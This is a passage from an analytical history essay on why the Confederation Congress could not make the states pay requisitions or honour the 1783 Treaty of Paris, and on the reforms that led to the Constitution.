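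*The Articles of Confederation Shows the Need for Direct Taxation*, published in *Economic Affairs*, offers a stronger defence of the system, treating the difficulty of raising money from the states as a benefit. The argument has some merit. A legislature that withheld money because it thought Congress would waste it was putting a low value on b, not free riding, although the payment records look the same in either case.

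### Whether the states could have paid

In *Redeeming the Republic*, the historian Roger Brown emphasizes the role of taxpayers. He argues that repeated outbreaks of popular resistance to tax crackdowns forced the state governments to retreat, leaving them unable to tax effectively for their own purposes or for Congress's. On this view, a legislature could vote the full quota in good faith and still have no money to send to Congress.

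The economy was in bad shape. Output per person fell by 46% between 1775 and 1790, according to the Journal of the American Revolution's *Insurrection and Speculation* (2022), which compares this with a fall of 48% in the Great Depression. The earlier fall took fifteen years and included a war, so we can learn little from the comparison about any particular tax year. The shortage of coin is more relevant to the requisitions. Williamson describes specie flowing abroad after the war to pay for imports, while Britain and Spain closed valuable markets to American exports. Prices fell by about half, land lost two-thirds of its value, and some farmers used whiskey as money.

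Farmers needed little coin for most purposes, because they grew their own food and ran long accounts with their neighbours, but they did need it when a tax collector demanded gold or silver. If they failed to pay, the sheriff could sell their property and charge them for the auction. Williamson cites the historian Terry Bouton's finding that in the decades after the war Pennsylvania sheriffs foreclosed on more people than the state had sent to fight in the Continental army. Pennsylvania had the best payment record in the Union, and these foreclosures were among the consequences.

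What a state could pay also depended on whom it taxed. In Massachusetts, about a third of the money from the new specie tax was to come from a poll tax, which charged every man over sixteen the same amount. Farmers there and elsewhere wanted heavier taxes on undeveloped land and on paper wealth such as government bonds, which the states often taxed lightly or not at all, but the legislatures mostly refused. Payments on the war debt took two-thirds or more of the direct tax revenue of nearly every state, and much of that money went to a small number of rich creditors. A legislature could therefore be unable to collect coin from poor farmers and also unwilling to seek it from wealthier people in the capital.

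Many contemporaries blamed weak legislatures for giving in to debtors who did not want to pay. In 1785 and 1786 alone, seven of the thirteen states printed paper money, according to an article on the History Cooperative's site, and much of it lost value. Debtors and taxpayers could use it to pay less than they owed, but Congress could not spend it abroad. Woody Holton, who wrote *Unruly Americans*, thinks historians still tell this story too readily. The Nation's review of the book summarizes the version he attacks as one in which an able elite rescued the country from democracy. Williamson's account of Massachusetts partly supports Holton. The state chose to repay its depreciated debts at face value and three years early. By 1786 its farmers, who were not refusing to pay for government in general, were paying four or five times as much tax as under British rule.

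Inability to pay explains the states' missed payments in the mid-1780s better than those in the years just before. Dougherty finds that the states were more able to raise money at the end of the war but less willing to hand it over. Foreign armies had recently brought in coin, yet the states paid only a small part of what Congress asked for in 1782. The coin shortage worsened later, so it cannot be the main reason for that early failure. It also does not explain why some states paid their own creditors but not Congress.

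The payment formula can account for both explanations if raising a dollar can cost a state more than a dollar. Suppose a legislature counts foreclosures, riots and lost elections, and puts the true cost of each dollar in coin at $1.50. With b = 3 and a thirteenth of the benefit, it would then need a private benefit of $1.27 instead of 77 cents. Hard times make every state less willing to pay, and payments suffer most where the local gain is smallest. A state that cannot obtain coin cannot pay, however large its private benefit.

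### Shays' Rebellion as a test case

In the autumn of 1786 Congress asked the states for soldiers, and almost every state had reason to want them. Armed farmers in western Massachusetts were closing courthouses to stop foreclosures and tax suits. In September a crowd led by Daniel Shays, a farmer and decorated veteran, obstructed the court at Springfield, where the Union kept an arsenal. *Reacting to Rebellion* (Dougherty 2000) recounts that Congress had heard of the unrest in August and that Henry Knox, the Secretary at War, began to organise a national response in late September.

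On 18 October Knox told Congress that nothing would be adequate except at least 500 men at Springfield. In *Gen. Henry Knox to Continental Congress, Oct. 18th, 1786*, he proposed enlarging the army to a corps of 1,500, which could guard the arsenal over the winter and then march to the frontier or disband. Congress went further. Two days later it voted to add 1,340 men to the 700 already in service, and it authorised a loan of $500,000 for them. Knox's *Letter from Henry Knox to George Washington Concerning Shay’s Rebellion* lists the quotas:

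| State | Additional men |
|---|---:|
| Massachusetts | 660 |
| New Hampshire | 260 |
| Connecticut | 180 |
| Rhode Island | 120 |
| Maryland | 60 |
| Virginia | 60 |

Fewer than 100 men enlisted. Governor James Bowdoin of Massachusetts instead raised a force of about 3,000, which Boston merchants paid for. Shays and his allies marched on the arsenal in late January 1787 but retreated under artillery fire. The state's troops then broke up the rebellion at Petersham.

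Cain and Dougherty (1999), in *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion*, conclude that the states had enough resources to fund a national army but did not contribute them. They blame free riding, and they think any system of voluntary requisitions would suffer from it. The small size of the request supports their conclusion. Congress wanted fewer than half as many men as Bowdoin raised, and the $500,000 loan was about an eighth of the requisition it had made that August. The twelve other states could very likely have found the money between them.

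The merchants' donations show that there was coin in Boston, but not that the legislature could have taxed it, since the merchants gave money to protect their own property and to reopen the courts where they sued their debtors. According to Dougherty's theory, a contributor needs a private benefit of that size. This benefit also helps explain why the money went to the state's force. Massachusetts had the most to gain from troops at Springfield, but Congress might have spent the state's money on troops along the Ohio, while the governor could send the state's own soldiers where he wanted them.

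The case is an imperfect test in other ways too. The official purpose of the new troops was to defend the frontier against Indians, although Knox told Washington that they would also strengthen the government "if necessary". A Virginia legislator who believed the official purpose might not have known that he was being asked to save Massachusetts. The attack on the arsenal also came only three months after Congress voted, and requisitions normally took much longer to produce anything. The failure to raise 1,340 men by January is therefore weaker evidence of free riding than a failure over two years would have been.

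The origin of the rebellion also supports Brown's side. Massachusetts had tried to pay both its share of the 1785 requisition and its own debts, and the attempt helped cause the revolt. According to Williamson, Bowdoin lost the April 1787 election by three to one, and 74% of the legislators lost their seats. The new legislature imposed no state taxes that year.

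## Why could Congress not make the states honour the Treaty of Paris?

In the Treaty of Paris, signed on 3 September 1783, Britain recognised American independence and the two countries settled claims left over from the war. Only Congress could make such a treaty, but several of its terms concerned debts, land and lawsuits, which state legislatures and state courts controlled. Congress had no court in which a British merchant could sue a Virginian. If a Virginia law kept the merchant out of the state's courts, Congress could not strike it down and could only ask the legislature to repeal it.

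Honouring the treaty would have cost the state treasuries much less than paying requisitions. Most of the cost would have fallen on citizens who owed money to British merchants or wanted damages from Loyalists, the Americans who had sided with the king.

### What the treaty required

Article 4 promised that creditors on both sides would meet with "no lawful impediment" in recovering the full sterling value of genuine debts from before the peace, according to the text in the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Papers of John Adams, volume 15*. The promise was binding, and the word "sterling" meant that debtors could not pay in depreciated American paper money.

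Article 5 was mostly a recommendation, which a state legislature could ignore without breaking a promise. Congress would "earnestly recommend" that the legislatures return confiscated estates to British subjects, and to people from British-held districts who had not fought against the United States. Other Loyalists could spend twelve months in any state trying to recover their property, and would have to refund what the new owner had paid for it. Only the article's last sentence was clearly binding. It protected people who had an interest in confiscated land through a debt or a marriage settlement.

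Every clause of Article 6 was binding. It barred the states from confiscating any more property or starting new prosecutions over anyone's part in the war. They also had to drop pending cases, release people held on such charges, and ensure that no one suffered further loss for the part they had taken. Article 7 required Britain to withdraw its armies, garrisons and fleets "with all convenient speed", without carrying away "any negroes or other property of the American inhabitants", but it set no deadline.

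John Jay, who had helped negotiate the treaty, was Congress's secretary for foreign affairs when he reported on its violations on 13 October 1786. His report, printed in the U.S. Department of State's *The Diplomatic Correspondence of the United States of America*, shows how much the difference between a promise and a recommendation mattered. Some Loyalists complained that South Carolina had ordered them to leave before they could recover their property. Jay answered that the state had let them come as a favour, since the treaty obliged Congress only to recommend that states admit them. South Carolina had returned many unsold estates in 1784, usually for a charge of 12% of their value, and Jay wrote that it had "shewn much mercy" and was "not responsible for not shewing more".

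### Virginia and its British creditors

During the war, Virginia let people who owed money to British merchants pay the state treasury in paper money instead. Between March 1778 and May 1780 debtors paid in £273,554, according to a list that the British government later gave to John Adams. The paper had lost so much value that this was worth only £12,035 sterling. Debtors made the largest payments in April and May 1780, when sixty paper pounds were worth one in coin. A planter who owed £600 could hand over paper worth £10 that spring and claim that he had paid in full.

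Other debtors had paid nothing, and their creditors also wanted interest. The merchants put eight years of lost interest at 40% of the principal, or £400 on a debt of £1,000. Americans thought it unfair to charge interest for years when war had cut off trade. In June 1786 the British foreign secretary, the Marquis of Carmarthen, partly agreed, but he pointed out that many of the contracts expressly provided for interest. Adams replied, by his own account in a letter of 16 June, that nobody signing such a contract had expected Parliament to drive the colonies out of the empire and forbid all dealings with them.

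After the peace, Virginia kept its laws against the recovery of British debts, citing Britain's treatment of people who had escaped from slavery. In April 1783 Thomas Walke, a Virginian, had gone to New York with some neighbours to reclaim people who had fled to the British. General Guy Carleton refused to hand them over, and Walke saw many Black people board ships for Nova Scotia. In resolutions of 22 June 1784, Virginia's assembly called this a breach of Article 7 and said it would withhold its "co-operation" until Britain made reparation or Congress judged repeal of the debt laws "indispensably necessary".

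Virginia had a real grievance, but it also wanted easier terms than the treaty allowed, whatever Britain did. Its position looks like conditional compliance and resembles Madison's later argument that one party's breach releases the others. But the assembly added that even after repeal, debtors should pay only at a pace that suited the state's "exhausted situation". A bill later that year would have spread the debts over seven annual instalments from April 1786, with no interest for the war years. It passed both houses but failed because some formalities were not completed.

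### New York's Trespass Act

New York's Trespass Act of 17 March 1783 let residents who had fled the British sue anyone who had occupied or damaged their property while the British held New York City. Defendants could not plead that they had acted under British military orders. Jay believed that no other legislature had ever passed such a law.

Elizabeth Rutgers, a widow whose family owned a brewery in the city, sued Joshua Waddington for £8,000 in rent. He was the agent of two merchants who had run the brewery during the occupation. Alexander Hamilton was one of Waddington's lawyers. According to the Journal of the American Revolution's *Rutgers v. Waddington* (2016), Hamilton argued that New York's constitution had adopted the English common law, and with it the law of nations, which overrode the act. He also argued that the peace treaty barred the claim.

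The Mayor's Court decided the case in August 1784. James Duane, who had helped draft the 1781 plan to give Congress coercive power over the states, presided as mayor. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Rutgers v. Waddington, 1784*, the court ruled that Waddington owed rent for September 1778 to April 1780, when the merchants held the brewery under a civilian official's authority, but not for May 1780 to March 1783, when they paid rent to the British under orders from the military command. Rutgers received £791, about a tenth of what she had asked for, according to the summary of the American Revolution Institute's *Arguments and judgment of the Mayor's court of the city of New-York*.

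The Historical Society probably claims too much when it calls this the first case to establish that a state law contrary to a treaty is void. Opponents of the ruling reported in *An Address from the Committee* (CSAC, 2025) that the court had found the treaty plea "insufficient" and had relied on the law of nations, which it refused to believe the legislature had meant to repeal. They accused the court of setting aside an act of the state, so they had no reason to hide a ruling that the treaty made the act void.

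Jay found the act itself still in force two years later. In May 1784, after both countries had ratified the treaty, New York passed another act that barred many Loyalists from voting or holding office and made it a crime for some of those who had left to be found in the state. Jay called the 1784 act "intemperate" and a clear violation of Article 6.

### Britain keeps the forts

The British army left New York City on 25 November 1783, but British garrisons stayed in forts on the American side of the new northern border, including Detroit and Niagara. Adams, the American minister in London, delivered a memorial on 8 December 1785 demanding that Britain give them up. Carmarthen took nearly three months to answer. Adams reported in *From John Adams to John Jay, 27 February 1786* that Carmarthen apologised for the delay, saying he had been waiting for information so that he could list all the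 state acts against creditors at once.

His reply, *To John Adams from the Marquis of Carmarthen, 28 February 1786*, admitted that Article 7 clearly required Britain to withdraw. But he wrote that Article 4 was just as clear, and that it would be folly to suppose only one party had to keep its word. Britain would carry out every article "whenever America shall manifest a real Determination to fulfil her Part". He enclosed 24 pages of grievances, sorted by state, with lists of the money debtors had paid into the treasuries of Virginia and Maryland.

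Britain had therefore identified the breaches and attached a penalty to them, which Congress could not do. But the penalty fell largely on people who had not committed the breaches. American fur traders and western settlers suffered from a British garrison at Detroit, while a planter near the Virginia coast could leave his creditor in Glasgow unpaid. A state legislature that listened mainly to debtors had little reason to comply.

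### Who broke the treaty first

Jay checked the British complaints law by law and rejected many of them. A New York act of 1782 on debts did not concern British creditors. In July 1783 the Virginia governor had ordered out people whom state law already excluded, not British commercial agents, as the merchants claimed. The merchants also complained that Pennsylvania lawyers were afraid to take their cases, a charge Adams passed on in his letter of 4 March 1786, but Jay thought a lawyer's reluctance was hardly a legal impediment.

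Jay upheld the main charges. Pennsylvania had stopped creditors from collecting the principal of old debts even after they won in court. South Carolina had spread repayment over several years. Massachusetts had told its courts to suspend judgment on wartime interest while it asked Congress what the treaty meant. Jay praised the state's fairness but still found a violation, because only the courts could interpret a treaty in a private lawsuit. He could not judge the complaints against Georgia because he had no copies of its laws, and he suggested that Congress buy the statutes of every state.

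His answer on which side broke the treaty first depended on dates, most of them in his report:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 March 1783 | Pennsylvania restricts the collection of old debts |
| 17 March 1783 | New York passes the Trespass Act; South Carolina passes a new confiscation ordinance |
| April 1783 | Walke sees Black people boarding British ships in New York |
| 3 September 1783 | The two countries sign the final treaty |
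| 25 November 1783 | The British leave New York City, taking formerly enslaved people with them |
| 14 January 1784 | Congress ratifies the treaty |
| 9 April 1784 | Britain ratifies the treaty |

Jay dated Britain's first violation to 25 November 1783 and concluded that the American violations came first. He wrote that they "afford excuse" to Britain's conduct rather than being justified by it. He did not think Britain would be to blame if it held the forts until the states stopped obstructing the treaty. In *To John Adams from John Jay, 1 November 1786*, he wrote that there had not been "a single Day" since the treaty took effect without a violation by one state or another.

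The order of events is less decisive than Jay suggested. The three states passed their acts before the final treaty, when only provisional articles existed, and Britain evacuated New York before either country had ratified. If we count from April 1784, when both had ratified, both sides were at fault almost from the start, although Britain could say that "all convenient speed" allowed it some time. Jay's date for the first British violation also looks late, since Virginia's resolutions, which he copied into his report, describe the sailings to Nova Scotia in the spring of 1783, but Pennsylvania and New York had acted a month before those sailings.

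Jay expected his view on the enslaved people whom the British carried away to be unpopular. He agreed that Britain had broken Article 7 by taking those who had fled to its lines on a promise of freedom, but he thought handing them back would have been "cruelly perfidious". He asked what the world would say if France invited American captives in Algiers to escape, protected them, and then returned them to their owners when it made peace. He proposed that Britain keep its word to the people it had freed and compensate their former masters. He wanted Adams to admit the American violations candidly and to negotiate an agreement on compensation and a date for Britain to leave the forts.

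### Congress appeals to the states

Congress took five months to act on the report, partly because too few delegates attended that winter to do business. On 21 March 1787 it passed three resolutions. They declared that no state legislature could interpret or obstruct a national treaty, called for the repeal of every act that conflicted with the Treaty of Paris, and recommended that every state word its repeal in general terms.

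Congress explained its reasons in the circular letter of 13 April that carried the resolutions to the governors, *Letter from President of Congress Arthur St. Clair to the State Executives*. If each legislature could interpret the treaty, the same article might mean different things in New Hampshire and New York. A treaty became part of the law of the land once Congress ratified it, without any vote in the states. On that reasoning, a state act that conflicted with the treaty was not binding. But Congress wrote that it hoped never to have to discuss whether such acts were valid even within their own states.

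Congress instead offered the states a model law based on Jay's proposal. Each legislature would repeal everything "repugnant to the treaty" without naming particular acts, and would direct its courts to decide cases by the treaty's true meaning. This spared legislators from admitting which of their laws violated the treaty and left the difficult decisions to judges. State courts would have enforced the treaty, which Congress could not do itself, but each legislature still had to consent.

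Several states agreed, and Jay told Adams at the end of July that some had removed their obstacles to the treaty. In September, Rhode Island declared it "fully binding" on its citizens as a law of the land. North Carolina also passed an act making the treaty state law, and its officials sent out a copy with a letter that appears in Documenting the American South. Virginia passed a repeal in December 1787 but suspended it until Britain gave up the forts and returned or paid for the enslaved people it had taken.

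Rhode Island's governor had told Jay in 1786 that British creditors could already sue there on the same terms as citizens, so the new act probably changed little. Virginia had much more to lose by opening its courts, and it and Britain each waited for the other to act first.

Adams gave Carmarthen the resolutions informally on 10 May 1787 and found him "Sincerely and highly pleased", according to the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Papers of John Adams, volume 19*. In September he followed up with a formal memorial listing what the states had done, but the British garrisons stayed where they were.

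### Would Britain have held the forts anyway?

Britain had its own reasons to hold the forts. They controlled much of the fur trade around the Great Lakes and helped Britain keep the friendship of Indian nations whose lands the treaty had placed inside the United States without consulting them. On 8 April 1784, the day before Britain ratified the treaty, the home secretary, Lord Sydney, instructed the governor of Quebec to hold the forts. Britain therefore decided to delay before it could know how the states would behave once the treaty was in force.

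The debts were still more than a pretext. The Pennsylvania and New York acts had been in force for a year when Sydney wrote, and British merchants pressed their government hard over the debts. Carmarthen also made a specific offer, which the states could have tested by repealing their laws. Virginia never repealed its laws unconditionally, so nobody can say whether he would have kept his word. Britain probably would have stayed for a few years anyway to protect the fur trade. The states' violations made it easier to stay much longer, because Britain raised the debts whenever Adams demanded the forts, and Congress's own foreign secretary thought that Britain had a good answer.

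### How the debts were settled

After 1789, British creditors could sue in new federal courts, under a Constitution that placed treaties above state law. In *Ware v. Hylton* (1796), Virginia debtors argued that they had discharged part of a British debt by paying paper money into the state treasury. The case report on FindLaw also recites a 1779 Virginia act that declared British subjects' property forfeit to the state. The Supreme Court ruled that Article 4 overrode Virginia's law and that the creditor could still recover the debt. Jay had reached the same view ten years earlier, adding that the state should repay the debtor the real value of what he had put into its treasury, with interest.

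A favourable ruling came too late for creditors whose debtors had died, moved away or gone bankrupt. In 1794 Jay negotiated a new treaty with Britain that covered these creditors' losses and the forts. The United States agreed to compensate creditors for losses caused by legal obstacles that the courts could no longer put right, and a joint commission was to decide the amounts. Britain agreed to leave the forts by 1 June 1796 and did so that year, although many of the debts were still unpaid, which suggests that they had never been its only reason for staying. Historians have argued ever since about whether Jay could have done better. Age of Revolutions' *The Jay Treaty of 1794* (2025) quotes Richard Hildreth, who sympathised with Jay's party and called the treaty defective but "the best that could be obtained".

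The commission met in Philadelphia and soon fell into disputes about which losses counted. In one claim, preserved by Digital Archive Ontario, the argument against the creditor was that in 1779 New York had condemned him by name as a supporter of the enemy and confiscated outright the debts owed to him. He also had to show that he was a British subject. The American commissioners walked out in 1799, and the two governments settled for a lump sum in a convention of 1802. The United States paid Britain £600,000 sterling in three instalments, about fifty times the value of the paper money that Virginia's debtors had paid into the state treasury. Because the federal government paid, taxpayers throughout the Union helped cover the cost of what a few state legislatures had done.

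## What repairs were tried, and what finally worked?

New York's legislature wanted a remedy for unpaid requisitions before the Articles took effect. British troops held the state's main port, and its leaders thought other states were leaving New York to bear the burden of the war. On 10 October 1780 the legislature told its delegates in Congress that whenever a state fell short in men, money or provisions, the army should march in and "compel it to furnish its Deficiency". That November, a convention of New England states and New York at Hartford called for a similar power, according to *Introduction to Ratification in New York* (CSAC, 2023).

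### Force against the states

Madison's committee turned this idea into its coercion amendment of March 1781. Madison was thinking of the navy more than the army. In a letter to Thomas Jefferson that April, quoted in *Coercive Powers Amendment* (Ruppert, 2015), he argued that two or three armed ships off the coast would make most states obey promptly.

The amendment needed the consent of every state not occupied by the enemy, including the states it was meant to punish. Congress referred it to a grand committee with a member from each state, which dropped the use of force. In July the committee proposed two modest changes, which would let Congress close the ports for up to sixty days in wartime and require state collectors to hand federal taxes directly to a federal receiver.

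In August a third committee, which included Edmund Randolph and Oliver Ellsworth, proposed letting Congress seize the property of any state that was behind in supplying men or money. *Committee Report on Carrying the Confederation into Effect* (CSAC, 2024) finds no evidence that Congress ever considered the report. Ruppert thinks anger at the army, which had been taking food, wagons and horses in exchange for depreciating paper, also turned the states against coercion. The victory at Yorktown in October made the matter less urgent.

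### The impost of 1781

Meanwhile, on 3 February 1781, Congress requested a 5% duty on imports and on captured ships and cargoes, to last until the war debt was paid. Each state legislature would have to consent to the duty only once, whereas every requisition required it to vote a new tax.

When Congress asked the states for the power to collect import duties, it was prepared to start without any state whose legislature could not meet because of the fighting. Less than a month later, Maryland completed ratification of the Articles, and the request became an amendment that needed the approval of all thirteen states, as *Grant of Power to Collect Import Duties* (CSAC, 2024) explains. By the autumn of 1782, twelve had agreed.

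Rhode Island refused the impost that November. Its legislature objected that the duty would fall hardest on trading states, bring in officers who did not answer to the state, and make Congress independent of the people it represented. Many Rhode Islanders also disliked paying speculators the full value of federal debt they had bought cheaply, according to *Introduction to Ratification in Rhode Island* (CSAC, 2023). Geake's *Paine in Providence* describes how Thomas Paine went to Providence to argue for the impost in the newspapers. Hamilton, Madison and Thomas FitzSimons wrote Congress's reply, which appears in Hamilton and Speer's *The Economic Policies of Alexander Hamilton* (2018). They answered the first objection by arguing that merchants would add the duty to their prices, so consumers in every state would pay it.

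Congress sent a delegation to Rhode Island that turned back when it learned Virginia had repealed its own consent to a federal tax. The repealing act, which USGenWeb reproduces, declared that letting anyone but the state assembly tax Virginians was "injurious to its sovereignty" and contrary to Article VIII. In the same session, the assembly barred British creditors from suing in the state's courts.

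### The impost of 1783 and New York's refusal

Congress made several concessions when it tried again on 18 April 1783. The new impost would last at most twenty-five years and pay only for the war debt. The states would appoint the collectors, but only Congress could remove them. Congress expected about $916,000 a year from the duties and asked the states to raise another $1.5 million a year through taxes of their own choosing.

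*Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (CSAC, 2024) shows that Congress had learned from Virginia's withdrawal. Nothing would take effect until every state had accepted the whole plan, but after that no state could leave on its own. These terms protected a state from paying while its neighbours did not, but they also left each state with a veto.

Approval took three years. Rhode Island agreed in March 1786, when its merchants controlled the government and wanted a national trade policy. In *To John Adams from John Jay, 7 April 1786*, Jay reported that only New York had yet to approve. Adams was confident that New York would give way. He wrote in *From John Adams to John Jay, 16 May 1786* that the state would now bear all the blame for the consequences and would find this "a greater Burthen than the Impost".

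Adams was wrong, because New York had a lot of money at stake. It had approved the 1781 impost in about six weeks, when the British held its port and it had no customs revenue to lose. After the war it set up its own duty, which, according to Johnson's *Impost Begat Convention*, supplied between a third and more than half of the state's revenue and kept land taxes low. Consumers in New Jersey and Connecticut paid part of the duty when they bought goods imported through New York.

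On 4 May 1786 New York passed an act granting the impost, but it kept control of the collection and reserved the right to pay Congress in the state's new paper money. Johnson points out that accepting New York's paper would have obliged Congress to accept weaker paper from other states, and none of it would have paid the Dutch. Congress rejected the act and asked Governor George Clinton to call a special session. Clinton replied that the state constitution did not allow it, according to the editors' note to *To John Adams from John Jay, 4 May 1786*. That constitution let him call one "on extraordinary occasions", so he had some choice. Congress asked again on 23 August, and the New York Assembly refused to change the act on 15 February 1787, according to *N.Y. Chronology* (CSAC, 2023).

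New York was the main obstacle, but not the only one. A congressional tally in Documenting the American South lists six states that had accepted the impost but not decided on the additional taxes, although the plan required every state to accept both. Congress seems to have been willing to start with the impost alone.

By 1786 every one of the thirteen legislatures had voted for a federal impost at least once, if we count New York's approval of the first version and Rhode Island's of the second. Congress never collected any money from either version, because all thirteen had to approve the same terms at the same time. If each state independently had a 90% chance of approving a proposal, the chance that all thirteen would approve it would be 0.9¹³, or about 25%. Requiring only eleven approvals would raise the chance to about 87%, and requiring nine would raise it to over 99%. This is a simplification,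 since real legislatures influenced one another. The last state to decide also had an additional reason to demand concessions, because the other twelve approvals had no effect without its own.

### New Jersey stops paying

New Jersey had few direct imports to tax and no western land to sell. Abraham Clark, who led the majority in its assembly, complained in December 1785 that New York and Pennsylvania could meet their quotas from import duties that New Jersey's consumers helped to pay. New Jersey also had to tax its citizens directly to meet its own quota. Clark suspected that some members of Congress wanted the requisition of 1785 to defeat the impost.

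According to McCormick's *New Jersey Defies the Confederation*, the New Jersey assembly voted 32 to 3 on 20 February 1786 not to comply with that requisition and repeated its plea for an impost. Its demand also applied to Rhode Island, which had not yet agreed, although accounts often say that New Jersey was refusing to pay until New York gave in. Within weeks, New York was the only state left to persuade. Congress sent three members to Trenton in March. They got the assembly to repeal its resolution, but it still voted no money.

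Since 1783 New Jersey had been paying the interest on federal debt that its own citizens held, so it was not an ordinary free rider. Each year it issued $83,358 in state money for this purpose and took it back in taxes, exactly its assigned share of the additional $1.5 million in Congress's 1783 plan. But under the requisition of 1785, states would get no credit for such payments after the end of the year, which Clark thought a poor reward for supporting the nation's credit. Withholding the money gave New Jersey no leverage over New York, which did not depend on federal spending in New Jersey. It did persuade some members of Congress that the Articles needed more than another appeal to the states.

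### Penalties for late payment

Charles Pinckney of South Carolina, one of the three members sent to Trenton, pressed Congress to take up reform that spring. He chaired the subcommittee that drafted seven amendments, according to the Quill Project's *The Pinckney Plan*. Congress received them on 7 August 1786, five days after its last requisition before the Convention. *Amendments to the Articles of Confederation Proposed by a Grand Committee* (CSAC, 2024) gives their text.

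A state that failed to pass the necessary tax laws on time would owe an extra 10% a year on its quota. On Virginia's latest quota, that came to about $64,600 a year. A state that supplied too few soldiers would owe what the missing soldiers would have cost, plus 12% a year. Late payers would also owe interest on their arrears, and states that had paid more than the average would earn interest.

Because a state could ignore a surcharge as easily as the original quota, the committee added a way to collect. Once a state was ten months late, Congress could tax its people directly, using the state's most recent tax law and its own assessors and collectors. The towns would be responsible if these officials failed to do their work. If the legislature obstructed them, Congress could appoint its own collectors and sheriffs. The draft described any further resistance that a state tolerated as an "open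 Violation of the federal compact" but did not authorise an army to deal with it.

Congress could do all this only if a majority of the states had complied with the requisition. The condition would have reassured a legislature that was willing to pay as long as others did. It would also have made the power useless when most states defaulted, as they did on the requisition of August 1786.

Two other proposed amendments dealt with problems that had troubled Congress for years. One would have required the consent of eleven states instead of thirteen for new revenue measures. The other would have let a federal court of seven judges hear appeals from state courts on the meaning of treaties, so a British creditor who lost in a Virginia court could have appealed there.

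Congress set 14 August for a debate on the amendments, but there is no record that it held one. Northern and southern delegates were quarrelling over Jay's proposed treaty with Spain, under which the United States would have given up use of the lower Mississippi for a generation in return for trade. Even if Congress had adopted the amendments, all thirteen legislatures would have had to confirm them.

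### The meeting at Annapolis

Congress asked the states for temporary powers over commerce in 1784, and in 1785 a committee drafted an amendment to grant it a permanent power (*Amendment to Grant Commercial Powers to Congress*, CSAC, 2024). Congress had obtained neither by the time a separate conference on trade, to which Virginia had invited the other states, met at Annapolis from 11 to 14 September 1786. Delegates from only five states took part. Rhode Island's delegates were still travelling when the conference ended.

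The delegates later cited the duties that states charged on one another's goods as one reason for the meeting. Yonce (2019), in *The Annapolis Convention of 1786*, thinks such complaints were exaggerated. New York did quarrel with its neighbours, and New Jersey retaliated by charging it rent for the Sandy Hook lighthouse, but most state duties targeted British goods, and the southern states charged few on goods from other states. Yonce thinks Congress's weakness in dealing with Britain and Spain was a better reason for reform.

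With so few states present, the delegates made no plan for trade. Instead, they called for all thirteen states to meet in Philadelphia the following May and make the federal constitution "adequate to the exigencies of the Union", as quoted in *A Multitude of Amendments, Alterations and Additions*. Congress endorsed a convention on 21 February 1787, six days after the New York Assembly's final refusal. Hamilton later summed up the connection as "Impost begat Convention". Johnson argues that the Confederation would have survived with small changes if the states had granted Congress the impost. That is plausible for the foreign debt, since the expected revenue exceeded even the enlarged French bill of 1787, but the impost would not have opened Virginia's courts to British merchants.

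### Why the Convention gave up on coercing states

The Virginia Plan, which opened the Convention's debates in late May, would have let the national government use force against a state that failed in its duty. Madison had helped prepare the plan and had supported coercion in 1781, but on 31 May he asked the delegates to postpone the clause. He said that force against a state would look "more like a declaration of war, than an infliction of punishment", and that the state would probably consider itself released from the Union. The idea returned in the New Jersey Plan of June, which kept requisitions and would have let Congress collect them in delinquent states. The Convention rejected that plan.

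Hamilton gave the fullest version of the argument in Federalist No. 16, published in December 1787. He expected states to default in groups, because the same grievances and hardships would affect several at once. A large state would find allies among its neighbours and perhaps abroad. Congress would need a standing army to subdue them, and the first war of this kind would probably destroy the Union. He had already written in 1782, in a passage Ruppert quotes, that such a contest would usually be between "distinct combinations" of states.

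His alternative was for the national government to make laws for individuals and enforce them in court, as state governments did. He wrote that it had to "carry its agency to the persons of the citizens". Suppose a merchant in Newport smuggles in the $1,000 worth of cloth to avoid the duty. A federal officer can seize the cloth, and a federal court can settle the dispute with that one merchant. If Congress had instead requisitioned the money from Rhode Island and the legislature had not acted, Congress would have had to punish everyone in the state or no one.

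Hamilton considered the objection that a hostile state could obstruct federal officers too. He answered that a legislature could defeat a requisition by doing nothing or acting evasively, and could always find an excuse. To defeat a federal law, it would have to resist openly, and its own judges and citizens might refuse to go along. This seems to me the central step in his argument, but it depends on citizens regarding the federal law as legitimate.

 

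Anti-Federalists objected that a distant legislature taxing individuals was a return to the kind of power Parliament had claimed. The Constitution also did not do away with force. When farmers in western Pennsylvania attacked the collectors of a federal whiskey tax in 1794, President Washington called out nearly 13,000 militia. But he was acting against the people who had broken the law rather than their state, and Pennsylvania's own militia marched with him.

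### The provisions that replaced requisitions

| Problem under the Articles | Provision in the Constitution |
|---|---|
| Congress depended on the legislatures for money | Article I, section 8 lets Congress lay and collect taxes and duties |
| States with ports kept the import duties | Article I, section 10 bars states from taxing imports without Congress's consent, except to cover inspection costs |
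| No national court could hear a creditor's claim | Article III creates federal courts for cases under federal laws and treaties |
| State laws obstructed treaties | Article VI, the Supremacy Clause, binds state judges to federal laws and treaties |
| One state could block any change | Article VII required nine states for ratification, and Article V requires three-quarters for amendments |

Article VII of the Constitution broke the Articles' rule that all thirteen legislatures had to approve any change, and it sent the Constitution to elected state conventions instead of the legislatures. Madison defended this in Federalist No. 43, partly with his earlier argument that a breach by one member of a league releases the rest. Because the Constitution would bind only the states that ratified it, a state that refused could stay out but could no longer stop the others.

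Opponents of the Constitution won most of the seats in New York's convention, but ten other states had ratified by the time it voted in July 1788. Johnson notes that New York City might well have left the state to join the Union, which would have made Albany the centre of a small country without a port. Enough opponents changed sides for the convention to ratify. Rhode Island stayed out until 29 May 1790, after redeeming much of its state debt in depreciated paper money. Earlier that month, the Senate had voted to cut off trade with it. Congress could never have put such pressure on a state under the Articles, which gave each state a veto.

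The new Congress passed its first import duties on 4 July 1789. Federal revenue came to about $4.4 million by the end of 1791, nearly all of it from customs. This was roughly $150,000 a month from August 1789, when collection began, compared with about $16,000 a month in specie from the states in the sixteen months to June 1786. Better enforcement explains only part of the increase. Some rates were higher than those proposed in 1783, including the duty on a gallon of Jamaica rum, which rose from about four cents to ten. Trade had also recovered, and some of the money would previously have gone to states such as New York.

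### Was the Confederation failing?

Fiske's *The Critical Period of American History* (1888) popularised the view that the Constitution had rescued a country close to collapse. Merrill Jensen attacked this view in *The New Nation* (1950), describing the 1780s as a time of recovery in which trade revived and the states dealt with their debts. He thought the Constitution's supporters had exaggerated the crisis to win a stronger national government. Ferguson's work on the debt supports part of Jensen's case, because the states were taking over what Congress owed to their citizens, as New Jersey did when it paid interest on that debt.

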